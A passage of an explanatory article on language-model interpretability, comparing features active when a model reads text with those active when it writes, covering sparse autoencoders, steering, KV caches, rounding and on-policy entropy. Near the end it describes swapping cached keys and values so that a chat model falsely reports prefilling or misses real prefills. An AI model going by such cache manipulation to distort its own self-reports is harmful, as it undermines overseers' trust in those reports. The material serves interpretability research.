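# Do the features found when a language model reads text match those active when it writes?

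## What is being compared when a model reads and when it writes

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Much of this research deals with features, which are patterns in the model's internal numbers that researchers take to stand for something a person could name. In a well-known example, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic extracted millions of features from the model Claude 3 Sonnet and ranked passages of text by how strongly they activated each one. For one feature, the top passages were essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, so they named it the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

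Other people wrote those passages, and Claude only read them. If someone now asks Claude to write a paragraph about the bridge, we can't tell from the label alone whether the same feature will be active while Claude writes it. To find out, we need to know how a model turns text into numbers and be precise about what "while Claude writes" means.

### From text to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single predictions, which Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write as

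$$\Pr(x_0,\dots,x_m)=\prod_{i=0}^{m}\Pr(x_i\mid x_0,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

To produce text, software picks a token from the model's distribution, either the most probable one or a random draw, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every token's vector in two steps. An attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector on its own. A mask blocks attention to later tokens, so the vector for the tenth token depends only on the first ten tokens. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so a passage of 100 tokens yields 3,200 hidden states, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. At each position, a last matrix converts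 the final layer's vector into scores for the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

That conversion can happen at every position, including in the middle of a text. When a researcher feeds a model a web page, the model computes a prediction after each token, but the software ignores it and supplies the page's actual next token, a practice called teacher forcing. So the model predicts even while reading, and when it writes, it has to process each of its own tokens before producing the next.

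### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Hidden states are hard to interpret number by number, because one number usually takes part in many unrelated things. A common hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states, and that they fit in more directions than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to undo this packing. Its first half, the encoder, turns a hidden state $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $a$:

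$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x+b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the hidden state from that list:

$$\hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ over a great many hidden states to make this quantity small:

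$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i$$

The squared term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the sum penalizes activity, which pushes most activations to zero. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without the sparsity penalty, the network could copy its input without separating anything. If $\lambda$ is too large, the reconstruction loses information. Templeton and colleagues also multiply each $a_i$ by the length of its decoder column, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and stretching the columns.

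In a toy example, the hidden state at the word "Gate" in a sentence about San Francisco has only two numbers, $x=(2.0,\ 1.5)$. The dictionary has three features, already labeled, and every encoder offset is −0.5.

| Feature | Encoder row | Row times $x$ | After offset | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridges | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| San Francisco | (0, 1) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| cooking | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0 |

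The hidden state is now represented by two feature activations, 1.5 for bridges and 1.0 for San Francisco. If the decoder directions equal the encoder rows and the decoder offset is (0.4, 0.4), the reconstruction is 1.5 × (1, 0) + 1.0 × (0, 1) + (0.4, 0.4) = (1.9, 1.4), which is close to the original but not identical. Real dictionaries work the same way but are much larger. The largest that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

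### How a feature gets its label

Training produces features with numbers but no labels. To label them, researchers run a large collection of existing text, called a corpus, through the model and record how strongly each feature activates on each token. They then collect the passages where a feature activates most strongly and look for what those passages share. With millions of features, nobody can read all the passages, so a second language model, called the explainer, usually writes the label.

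In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) record activations over 10 million tokens of web text, 256 tokens at a time. For each feature, an explainer model receives 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short interpretation. Another model then uses only that interpretation to distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that do not, and the interpretation is scored on how well the model does. They put the cost of the interpretations at $200 per million features.

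A feature's label depends on the passages used to write it. Labels based only on the strongest activations tend to be crisp but too narrow, while labels based on the whole range can be too vague to mean much, so many pipelines mix the two. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer gets up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero range. The corpus also matters, because a feature that never activates on it gets no label. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that about 15% did not activate on any of 10 million tokens. With a corpus closer to the dictionary's training data, that fell to 1%.

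This procedure uses no text that the model wrote. Such text is often missing from the dictionary's training data too. Templeton and colleagues, for example, trained their dictionary on text that contained none of the formatted human–assistant dialogue in which people use Claude.

The procedure also leaves out a feature's effect on the model's output. The explainer receives only examples of where the feature fired and must infer the effect from them. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, each example ends at the activating token and includes up to 32 tokens before it, so the explainer does not receive the next word.

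The search also starts from passages where the feature fired, so it reveals little about how often the feature fails to activate on text that fits its label. Templeton and colleagues separate specificity (when the feature is active, the concept is present) from sensitivity (when the text matches the label, the feature is active), and report having more difficulty measuring sensitivity. The scoring step includes passages where the feature was inactive, but those also come from the corpus. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests sensitivity more directly by checking whether the feature activates on newly generated passages meant to trigger it. A paragraph Claude writes about the bridge is also new text that fits the label, so the opening question is partly about sensitivity.

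### Other tools for finding and testing directions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off hidden states. For example, they might collect the hidden state $h$ for each of a set of true and false statements, then fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w\cdot h+b$ is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. A probe that works shows that the hidden states contain the information in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it.

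Steering means adding a direction $v$ to hidden states during a run, $h'=h+\alpha v$, to see how the output changes. With an SAE, researchers can instead encode the hidden state, raise one feature's activation, decode, and run the remaining layers on the result. Templeton and colleagues used a version of this method to hold the bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded value in contexts where it had been inactive. This kind of experiment shows what the feature can cause when forced on, but not whether it activates on its own when Claude writes about the bridge.

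Ablation instead removes something from the hidden state. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions, then $h'=h-QQ^{\top}h$ is the hidden state without them. In the toy example, removing the "bridges" direction from (2.0, 1.5) leaves (0, 1.5). If the model then fails at a task, the removed part may have been necessary for it, or removing other directions may have caused the same failure. To distinguish these explanations, careful studies compare the result with the removal of other directions of similar size.

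The logit lens projects an internal vector straight onto the vocabulary, skipping the layers in between:

$$\ell(x)=W_{\mathrm{unembed}}^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(x)$$

LN is the model's final normalisation step, and $W_{\mathrm{unembed}}$ is the matrix that normally produces the scores for the next token. Researchers apply both to a feature's decoder direction to list the tokens it promotes. In an example from Shu and colleagues, a passage that strongly activates one feature discusses how cooking changes native starch, while the tokens that feature promotes include "food", "Foods" and "products".

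### Four differences between reading and writing

Researchers who compare a model's reading with its writing may be changing the pass, the author, the position or the function.

A model processes tokens in one of two kinds of pass, prefill or decode. In prefill, the software sends all the prompt's tokens through the model together. At every layer, it stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, in the KV cache, because later tokens will need them for attention. In decode, each new token goes through the model alone and uses the cached vectors of all earlier tokens. Xiao and Zhu liken prefill to encoding, since it builds up context for the steps that follow. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) were concerned that researchers commonly estimate steering directions from prefill states and then rely on them during decode. In *DecodeShare*, they compared hidden states from decode steps on several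 tasks with the prefill state at the last token of the prompt. Comparing the two passes shows whether states from one can replace states from the other, and the simplest test is whether identical text gives identical states in both.

The author is whoever produced the text. The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. A language model's policy is its distribution over next tokens. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of training methods, calls learning on-policy when the text comes from the current model and off-policy when it comes from elsewhere. The same terms can describe text that a model only reads. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct replies to the same 20 prompts from itself and from four other models, and measured how spread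 out its next-token predictions were on each. The model read all the replies, including its own, as finished text. A comparison like this shows whether a text's origin affects the model even when it is only reading.

There is a general reason to care about origin. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) compares the average misbehaviour someone would measure on a fixed set of responses with the average on the model's own, and gives a limit on the gap:

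$$\lvert\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{gen}}-\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{disc}}\rvert\le 2L_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_\theta,Q)$$

$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the average score on the model's own responses, $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{disc}}$ is the average score on the fixed ones, $L_{\max}$ is the worst possible score for one response, and TV measures how far apart the two distributions of text are, from 0 (the same) to 1 (no overlap). The same reasoning applies to a feature's average activation if activations have an upper limit. It allows the average to differ between web text and model output when the two kinds of text differ, but it does not show that any particular feature's average does.

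Position is a token's place in the conversation. Chat models receive text with markers that divide it into user turns and assistant turns, and a sentence can appear in either. G. and Lindsey varied this too, placing the same replies in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, or in plain text without markers. Varying position tests whether the model handles a sentence differently because of the role the format gives it. The hidden state at the last token before a reply could be counted as either reading or writing, because the token belongs to the prompt but the model uses that state to produce the reply's first token. Templeton and colleagues looked there, just before the assistant's response, for features connected with an untruthful answer.

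A feature's function, meaning the job it does, can vary while pass, author and position all stay the same. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and promotes words related to war. It seems to serve phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither the activating text nor the promoted words would suggest alone. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description.

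In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) define input and output features and give a score for each. An input feature is activated by the same tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for it. An output feature, when amplified, makes its highest-ranked tokens more likely to come next. Studies of function examine what a feature's activity does, while studies of pass, author and position examine when the feature is active. The Golden Gate Bridge feature could be active throughout Claude's paragraph but only register that the bridge has come up, while other features produce the words.

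An ordinary chatbot answer differs from a web page in pass, author and position, so simply comparing the two doesn't show which difference matters. Published comparisons often have this problem to some degree. Shao and colleagues take their prefill state from the end of the prompt and their decode states from later tokens, so pass and position change together. G. and Lindsey began one analysis by comparing a base model (one with no training as an assistant) on web text with a chat model on its own replies, and they point out that this varies the model, the format and the author. They then ran a control that used a single chat model and a fixed format, and replaced only the assistant's replies with another model's. This comes much closer to isolating the author, but the words changed too, because two models rarely give the same reply.

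## Whether the same text gives the same activations when read and when written

The pass is the easiest of the four differences to settle, because the architecture limits what a hidden state can depend on. If a model writes an answer and a researcher feeds the same tokens back to it in the same context, the hidden states should be the same both times, except for rounding.

The argument goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, the vector at position $t$ depends only on the token there and its position number. The first layer's attention step adds information from positions 1 to $t$, because the mask blocks later ones, and its feed-forward step uses only the vector at position $t$. So the result depends on tokens 1 to $t$ and the weights. The second layer works on those results under the same restriction, and so does every layer above it:

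$$h_t^{(\ell+1)}=F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

$F_\ell$ stands for everything the layer does, and it contains only fixed weights. It has no input that indicates who wrote the token at position $t$ or when they wrote it.

The KV cache may look like an exception, since each decode pass relies on it. But the keys and values in it are just hidden states multiplied by fixed matrices, as *InfoFlow KV* (2026) sets out:

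$$k_t=W_K\,h_t,\qquad v_t=W_V\,h_t$$

Many models also rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position. Storing these vectors avoids recomputing them and doesn't change them. Zhang (2026) uses this fact in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* to propose a market in precomputed caches. A publisher could process a popular document once and sell the cache to many users, because the cache's entries are the same whatever question follows the document.

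The remaining difference is sampling, but only the chosen token goes back into the model, so a word given a 90% probability enters the same way as one given 1%. Later activations may still reflect that a word was unexpected, because attention gives the model access to the earlier states from which it made its prediction, but those states are also present when it reads the text.

### A three-token example

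Suppose the prompt is "Golden Gate" and the model writes "Bridge". In a toy model with one layer, each vector is a single number, and the three tokens start as 1, 2 and 3. A token's key equals its starting number, and its value is three times that number. Attention averages the values so far, weighting each by its key, and adds the average to the token's starting number. (Real models set the weights by comparing the keys with a third vector, the query, from the current token.)

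| Token | Start | Key | Value | Weighted average | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Gate | 2 | 2 | 6 | (1×3 + 2×6) / 3 = 5 | 7 |
| Bridge | 3 | 3 | 9 | (1×3 + 2×6 + 3×9) / 6 = 7 | 10 |

When the model writes, prefill computes the first two rows and caches their keys and values. The software then picks "Bridge", and the next decode pass uses the cached numbers to compute the third row, which gives a hidden state of 10. When the model reads all three tokens, a single prefill pass computes the whole table and gives the same hidden state. If the researcher feeds back "Bridge" without the prompt, the average is 9 and the hidden state is 12.

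Small tests on real models agree with the argument. Zhang loaded a saved cache into Qwen3-4B, continued the text, and compared the result with a run that processed everything from scratch. All 24 tokens matched, and the next-token scores that were checked differed by at most 0.02. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models of up to 4 billion parameters write 30 tokens with a cache, then again by reprocessing the full text at every step. Each model wrote the same tokens both ways.

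Qasim and colleagues also replaced the hidden states from a question about France with those from a question about the capital of Australia. Whichever layer they swapped, the model answered "Canberra" with exactly the probabilities it had given for the Australian question. The formula predicts this because everything above a layer depends only on the hidden states that enter it.

### How the conditions fail in practice

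The match holds only if several things stay the same between the two runs, and ordinary research practice can change any of them.

| What has to stay the same | A common way to change it |
|---|---|
| Tokens | A researcher saves the answer as plain text, and the tokenizer later splits a word differently |
| Earlier context | The second run leaves out the question or the system prompt |
| Chat formatting | The answer moves into the user's turn or loses its turn markers |
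| Weights | A chat model writes the answer and its base model reads it |
| Interventions | Steering is on during writing and off during reading |

Steering can affect later tokens even after it stops. The model computes keys and values from the steered hidden states, and these remain in the cache. Later tokens attend to them, so their hidden states differ from those computed when the model reads the same text without steering.

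Leaving out context is probably the easiest mistake to make. The labeling pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, for example, processes text 256 tokens at a time. If someone ran a long chatbot answer through it, the model would process the start of each window without the text before it.

Geng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RelayCaching*, measured how a model's keys and values for the same text change when the text before it changes. They wanted to speed up systems in which one copy of a model passes its output to another, by reusing the keys and values the first copy computed while writing. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct summarize Wikipedia passages in up to 512 tokens and saved the cache entries from decode. They then placed each summary after a new prefix, built from a question, and computed its entries again in prefill.

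The two sets of entries remained similar overall. The keys agreed closely, while the values kept roughly the same length but shifted in direction. The shift was largest in the middle layers and strongly affected a small share of tokens, some of them near the start of the summary. Five other models showed the same pattern. Because the prefix changed along with the pass, the experiment doesn't show that decode caused the shift, and according to the formula, the prefix did. A shift in the middle layers is a problem for interpretability because features are often taken from there. Templeton and colleagues, for example, took theirs from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet.

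A missing prompt can hurt performance even when most of the activations look similar and the average shift is modest. When a second copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reused the old entries without correction, accuracy on the grade-school maths benchmark GSM8K fell from 86% to 40%. Recomputing only the critical range of layers brought it back to 86%. On a coding benchmark, with a different model, reusing entries without correction lowered the score by less than one percentage point.

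The software can also make the activations differ. Zhang points out that the continuation needs the right position numbers and access to the whole cached text, or the outputs diverge. The outputs also diverged when Zhang compressed the cache by storing its entries as 8-bit integers, and only 16 of 32 tokens matched the uncompressed run.

Qasim and colleagues' method for rebuilding keys and values failed more severely on Gemma 3 4B. Most of the model's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the method ignored that window. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, fell from 49% to 25%, about what guessing would give. The fault lay in the reconstruction, because the same model had written identical text with and without a cache when the ordinary software handled the window.

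### Rounding differences between prefill and decode

The activations are identical only in exact arithmetic. Computers usually run language models with 16-bit numbers, which have few digits, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In FP16, a common 16-bit format, numbers just above 2,048 are spaced two apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, and adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and the total is then 2,050. Prefill handles many tokens at once and decode only one, so the hardware may add the same terms in a different order.

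Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, report by far the largest effect. They ran LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B in FP16 on 700 GSM8K problems, with and without a cache. All 31,500 pairs of runs produced different texts, even when the software always took the most probable token. The states from the first prefill were identical, and the differences began in decode. In a smaller comparison in FP32, no token changed on any of 600 problems per model, which is good evidence that caching changes the output only through rounding.

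The size of their FP16 effect is harder to believe. The average KL divergence between the two runs' next-token distributions, which is zero for identical distributions, was above 10 in the main experiment but only about 0.11 in the FP16 half of the smaller comparison, where about 1% of tokens or runs flipped. They also report nearly unrelated hidden states early in decode, with a cosine similarity of 0.015 in Mistral's first layer (1 would mean the same direction). But they measure a rounding error of about 0.036% in a single attention sum, which could hardly turn a vector that far in one layer.

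The two runs had probably already picked different tokens, so the comparison was between hidden states for different words. By their count, most pairs diverged at the first generated token. But rounding alone shouldn't make most pairs diverge so early. Qasim and colleagues found no divergence in 30 tokens with BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds more coarsely than FP16, although they used different hardware and far fewer texts. Some other difference between the two code paths may have contributed to the 100% figure.

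Chodavarapu and Xu also argue that the error is in the KV cache, not the hidden states, because copying hidden states from one run to the other at one decode step didn't remove it. If so, researchers who look only at hidden states could miss something. But the model computes every cache entry from a hidden state, and both runs keep rounding after the copy, so the remaining error isn't evidence that the cache stores separate information. Chodavarapu and Xu say they have not yet tried copying the cache entries directly.

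*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a better guide to the size of rounding errors, though it mainly compares two number formats, BF16 and FP16, rather than reading and writing. On 50 GSM8K problems, the final token's hidden state differed between the formats by about 1% of its length in TinyLlama-1.1B and about 2% in Qwen2.5-3B. Du, Khan and colleagues also kept the format fixed and changed only the number of texts processed together, from one to eight, and the difference was again about 1%. This second comparison is closer to prefill versus decode, because only the grouping of the work changes.

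A 1% error in the hidden state would barely affect a strongly active feature. In the earlier toy example, the hidden state (2.0, 1.5) has length 2.5, so a 1% error shifts it by at most 0.025 in any direction. The "bridges" activation of 1.5 could become anything between 1.475 and 1.525, and "cooking" would stay at zero. A feature could switch on or off if it is close to its threshold or if its activation is tiny compared with the length of the hidden state. None of these studies measured features directly, so this estimate is based on the size of the hidden-state error.

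Practical evidence also suggests that rounding leaves hidden states recognizable. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a way to check that a provider ran the promised model, using a compact record of its activations. The check tolerates the rounding differences caused by changes in hardware and in the order of operations. In the reported tests, it caught every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm.

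### When a rounding error changes a token

Small errors can still produce different texts. Let $a$ be the token with the highest score $z_a$, let $b$ be a competitor, and let $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ be the amounts by which rounding changes their scores. As Du and colleagues show, $b$ overtakes $a$ exactly when

$$\delta_b-\delta_a>z_a-z_b$$

If the scores are 5.00 and 4.98, lowering the first by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.02 would change the choice. The same errors wouldn't affect the choice between scores of 5.00 and 3.00. In TinyLlama, rounding typically changed each score by about 0.026.

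Whether rounding changes the text depends more on how close the top two token scores are than on the size of the error. TinyLlama wrote different answers in BF16 and FP16 on 59 of 100 GSM8K problems. Where the answers split, the top two scores were 0.039 apart on average, against 5.7 at comparable points in the answers that agreed. The hidden-state error in the last layer was no larger in the answers that split. Across all the models and benchmarks that Du and colleagues tried, 49% to 100% of prompts gave different texts in the two formats. After the first changed token, each run continues from its own text, so the gap in hidden states reflects different words as well as rounding.

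For this reason, when comparing reading with writing, it's safer to save the token IDs from the first run and feed them back than to have the model generate the answer again. *DiFR* (2025), another proposal for checking providers, feeds back the prompt and answer together and gets the scores and activations at every position from one prefill pass. Rounding can then change the activations slightly, but not the text.

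### Tracing a mismatch to its cause

Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on some token while the model writes, but 0 when the model reads the saved tokens in the same context. Rounding is an unlikely cause unless 8 is tiny compared with the length of the hidden state. The researcher should first check for a missing system prompt, wrong position numbers, a compressed cache or steering left on. Mixture-of-experts models may be an exception. They send each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, so when the choice between networks is close, a rounding error could change which ones are used and cause a larger difference in activations. Qasim and colleagues tested no such models.

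Any gap beyond rounding error that Shao and colleagues found between prefill and decode states has to come from differences in the tokens or their positions, not from the type of pass.

Equal activations also don't show what a feature does. The model predicts the next word even when it is reading, so a feature that only affects this prediction can be fully active while the model reads a web page, where the prediction has no effect on the text.

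## Text the model wrote compared with text others wrote

A language model computes the same hidden states for the same text in the same context, whoever wrote it. Authorship can therefore affect those states only through the words and how well they fit the preceding text.

G. and Lindsey measured this effect with two quantities. Entropy measures how spread out the model's prediction is, and surprise measures how unlikely the actual next token was:

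$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad S=-\log p(\text{actual token})$$

If a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.33 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The likely token has a surprise of 0.11 nats and the unlikely one 2.30. Tokens sampled from this distribution have an average surprise of 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.33 nats, the same as the entropy. This holds for any distribution, so when a model samples text from its own unadjusted predictions, the surprise equals the entropy on average. Text from elsewhere can be more or less surprising. An author who picked each token half the time would average 1.2 nats, and one who always picked the likely token would average 0.11.

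### Lower entropy on the model's own replies

G. and Lindsey's 20 prompts were simple questions, such as how vaccines work or what causes earthquakes. Entropy was three to four times lower when a model read its own replies than when it read another model's, across model families and sizes.

The low entropy depended on the format as well as the author. Of the three positions tested, it appeared mainly in the assistant's turn. It was strongest when the model had its default Assistant persona, and weaker when a system prompt gave it another character to play. So a model doesn't become more confident every time it reads its own words.

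G. and Lindsey trace the effect to post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They followed it through the training stages of OLMo-3, an open model family. Supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and DPO (training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers) were enough to produce some of the effect. Neither method needs text freshly sampled from the model during training, so it is surprising that they affect how the model handles its own text. G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training may make the model more confident in assistant-formatted text, so that its replies contain more low-surprise tokens, which then lower its entropy further. They don't have a full account.

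### How one surprising token changes the next prediction

The cascade depends on surprise affecting later entropy, which G. and Lindsey tested one token at a time. They took a fixed context and recorded the entropy $H$ of the model's prediction. They then appended one token with surprise $S$, chosen from anywhere between the most likely continuation and fairly unlikely ones, and recorded the new entropy $H'$. The results fit a straight line:

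$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

The fraction on the right measures how much more surprising the token was than expected. The slope $a$ was similar for a chat model starting its replies, the same chat model reading web text, and its base model reading web text. In all three cases, a token that was more surprising than expected made the model less certain about what came next.

The offset $\beta$ was near zero on web text but strongly negative in the chat condition, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. G. and Lindsey connect this to the chat format. But they took all the chat measurements at the first token of a reply, and predictions often become much more certain once a reply has begun, so part of the offset could come from that position. Measurements from the middle of replies would help to separate the effect of position from that of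 the chat format.

Surprise can also lower entropy in a base model. When G. and Lindsey had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue web text at the ordinary sampling temperature, its entropy stayed roughly flat. At lower temperatures, which favour likely tokens, entropy fell as the text went on.

Another model's reply contains more tokens to which the reading model assigned low probability, and each one makes the reading model's next prediction less certain. At least part of the entropy gap could therefore arise without the model recognizing who wrote the text.

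### Comparing sets of hidden states

G. and Lindsey also asked whether the model represents surprise and entropy in the same way on different kinds of text. They sorted hidden states into bins by a quantity such as the surprise of the token just read, then averaged the states in each bin to get a centroid. With 20 bins from low to high surprise, the centroids trace a curve through the space of hidden states. They repeated this for eight quantities, including the entropy of the current prediction, the entropy of the prediction one step ahead, and running averages of both entropy and surprise.

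They compared these curves in two ways. Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

G. and Lindsey subtracted each curve's overall mean, calculated the cosine between centroids at matching values, and averaged the results. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

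Centered kernel alignment (CKA) ignores direction and compares the internal layout of two sets of points. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets, with one centroid per row and the means already subtracted. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) gives the linear version as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert}$$

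The norm here is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) notes that CKA doesn't change when all the activations in one set are scaled by the same factor. Rotating a set doesn't change it either.

Here is a toy case with three bins and two numbers per hidden state:

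| Surprise | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | (−3, 1) | (−1, −3) |
| Medium | (0, −2) | (2, 0) |
| High | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |

Set B is set A rotated by 90 degrees, so the cosine is zero for all three bins. For the low bin, the dot product is (−3)(−1) + (1)(−3) = 0. But the distances within each set are the same, with low and high 6 apart and medium about 4.2 from each. The numerator of the CKA fraction is 360 and the denominator is √360 × √360, so CKA is 1.

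A rotation like this could make a probe fail even though the information is still there in another direction. Suppose a researcher finds that the first number tracks surprise in set A, where it rises from −3 to 0 to 3. In set B, the first number goes −1, 2, −1, so a probe that reads it would no longer track surprise.

### The measured rotation

G. and Lindsey collected centroids from a base model reading web text, from its chat version reading the same web text, and from the chat version on assistant replies in chat format. They call the last two conditions off-policy and on-policy. At layer 21 of Llama-3.1-70B, they found the following:

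| Comparison | Mean cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and chat model, both on web text | 0.33 to 0.74 for seven quantities; 0.07 for incoming entropy | Low only for incoming entropy (0.19) |
| Base model on web text and chat model on its own replies | −0.06 to −0.38 for all eight | At least 0.79 for six; 0.16 for incoming entropy and 0.23 for previous surprise |

Incoming entropy is the entropy of the prediction from which the token just read was drawn, and previous surprise is the surprise of the token before that one.

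On web text, post-training left most of the directions roughly unchanged. On the chat model's own replies, none of the directions matched the base model's, but most of the curves kept their layout. G. and Lindsey found the same pattern across all 80 layers when they compared the chat model on web text with the chat model on its own replies. This comparison uses one set of weights, so post-training alone can't explain why the directions rotated.

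The high CKA values are weaker evidence of a shared shape than they may seem. If two sets of centroids each lie on a straight line, CKA equals the squared correlation between their positions along those lines. A CKA of 0.79 would then mean a correlation of 0.89, which any two steadily rising curves could easily reach.

CKA also depends on the number of points. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows with random data that the standard version gives inflated values when dimensions far outnumber samples. G. and Lindsey have 20 or 40 centroids per curve, and Llama-3.1-70B's hidden states have 8,192 dimensions. Inflation can't fully explain the scores, because two quantities scored only 0.16 and 0.23. But those low scores may not reflect a real change of shape, since *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity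 bias in recurrent neural networks* shows that irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations. Shuffling the order of the bins would show what score to expect by chance.

### What could cause the rotation

G. and Lindsey attribute the rotation to on-policy generation, which can cause it only through the replies and their context. Web text and assistant replies differ in topic, style, formatting and predictability, and only the replies have chat markers around them.

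Binning could also turn such differences into a rotation, because each centroid averages all the tokens in its bin. A token with a surprise of 3 nats might often be a surname or a number in web text, but the first word of a new paragraph in a chat model's reply. The hidden states for those tokens, and therefore the centroids, would differ for reasons unrelated to surprise. Researchers could check this by using only the same words in both conditions.

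G. and Lindsey's control with another model's replies rules out the weights and the chat markers as causes, but not the style of the text or how unexpected it is to the model. So even a large rotation in that control wouldn't show that the model recognizes its own text.

### Which representations affect the output

To find out which representations the model uses, G. and Lindsey steered hidden states toward centroids and measured the entropy of the resulting predictions. Steering toward high-surprise centroids raised entropy, and steering toward low-surprise ones lowered it. The change was roughly as large as the difference in surprise between the bins.

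When G. and Lindsey steered with the on-policy entropy centroids across bins ranging from 0 to 0.93 nats, output entropy changed by only 0.04 nats in chat contexts and 0.06 on web text. If the model used this representation to set its uncertainty, output entropy should have changed by close to 0.93 nats. So a direction can track entropy closely as the model writes replies and still have very little effect on the next prediction.

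G. and Lindsey steered surprise across layers 0 to 39 but entropy only across layers 4 to 20, although they steered entropy more strongly. Entropy may have its effect in later layers. Still, the two tests gave very different results, and repeating the entropy test over the wider range would be easy.

### Topics chosen before the reply

Some of a text's effect comes from whether it fits what the model was about to write. G. and Lindsey used eight pairs of prompts, each with one open and one specific prompt, such as a request to think of a food and a request to describe haggis. Across 50 sampled replies to each open prompt, the chat model chose the same topic far more often than the base model did.

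They then prefilled the reply with a few words about the specific topic, taken from the chat model's own answer to the specific prompt. In all eight domains, the chat model's later entropy was higher when these words followed the open prompt than when they followed the specific one. The difference can't come from the author or style of the opening words, which were the same in both cases. It is also unlikely to come from the open prompt leaving more room for varied continuations, because that should raise the base model's entropy too, and the base model showed the reverse. The most natural explanation is that the chat model had already settled on a topic and the prefill conflicted with it.

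In another experiment, G. and Lindsey asked the chat model to answer a question and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. They overwrote the cached keys and values for the user's question with those from the paired question. When an open prompt received the cache from a specific prompt, the model falsely reported prefilling in all eight domains, at least for some timings of the swap. The reverse test used five domains where the model usually reported real prefills correctly. When the swapped cache matched the prefilled topic, the probability of reporting a prefill, originally 0.56 to 0.99 depending on the domain, fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.

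The swap worked even when it started after the reply was complete, so the model seems to compare topic and reply only when it has to report on them. G. and Lindsey also split the effect into a part along the entropy and surprise centroids and a remainder. The part along the centroids changed nothing, and the remainder reproduced the full effect. The model's reports therefore rely on different information from the surprise signal that affects its entropy.

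### Separating style, low surprise and authorship

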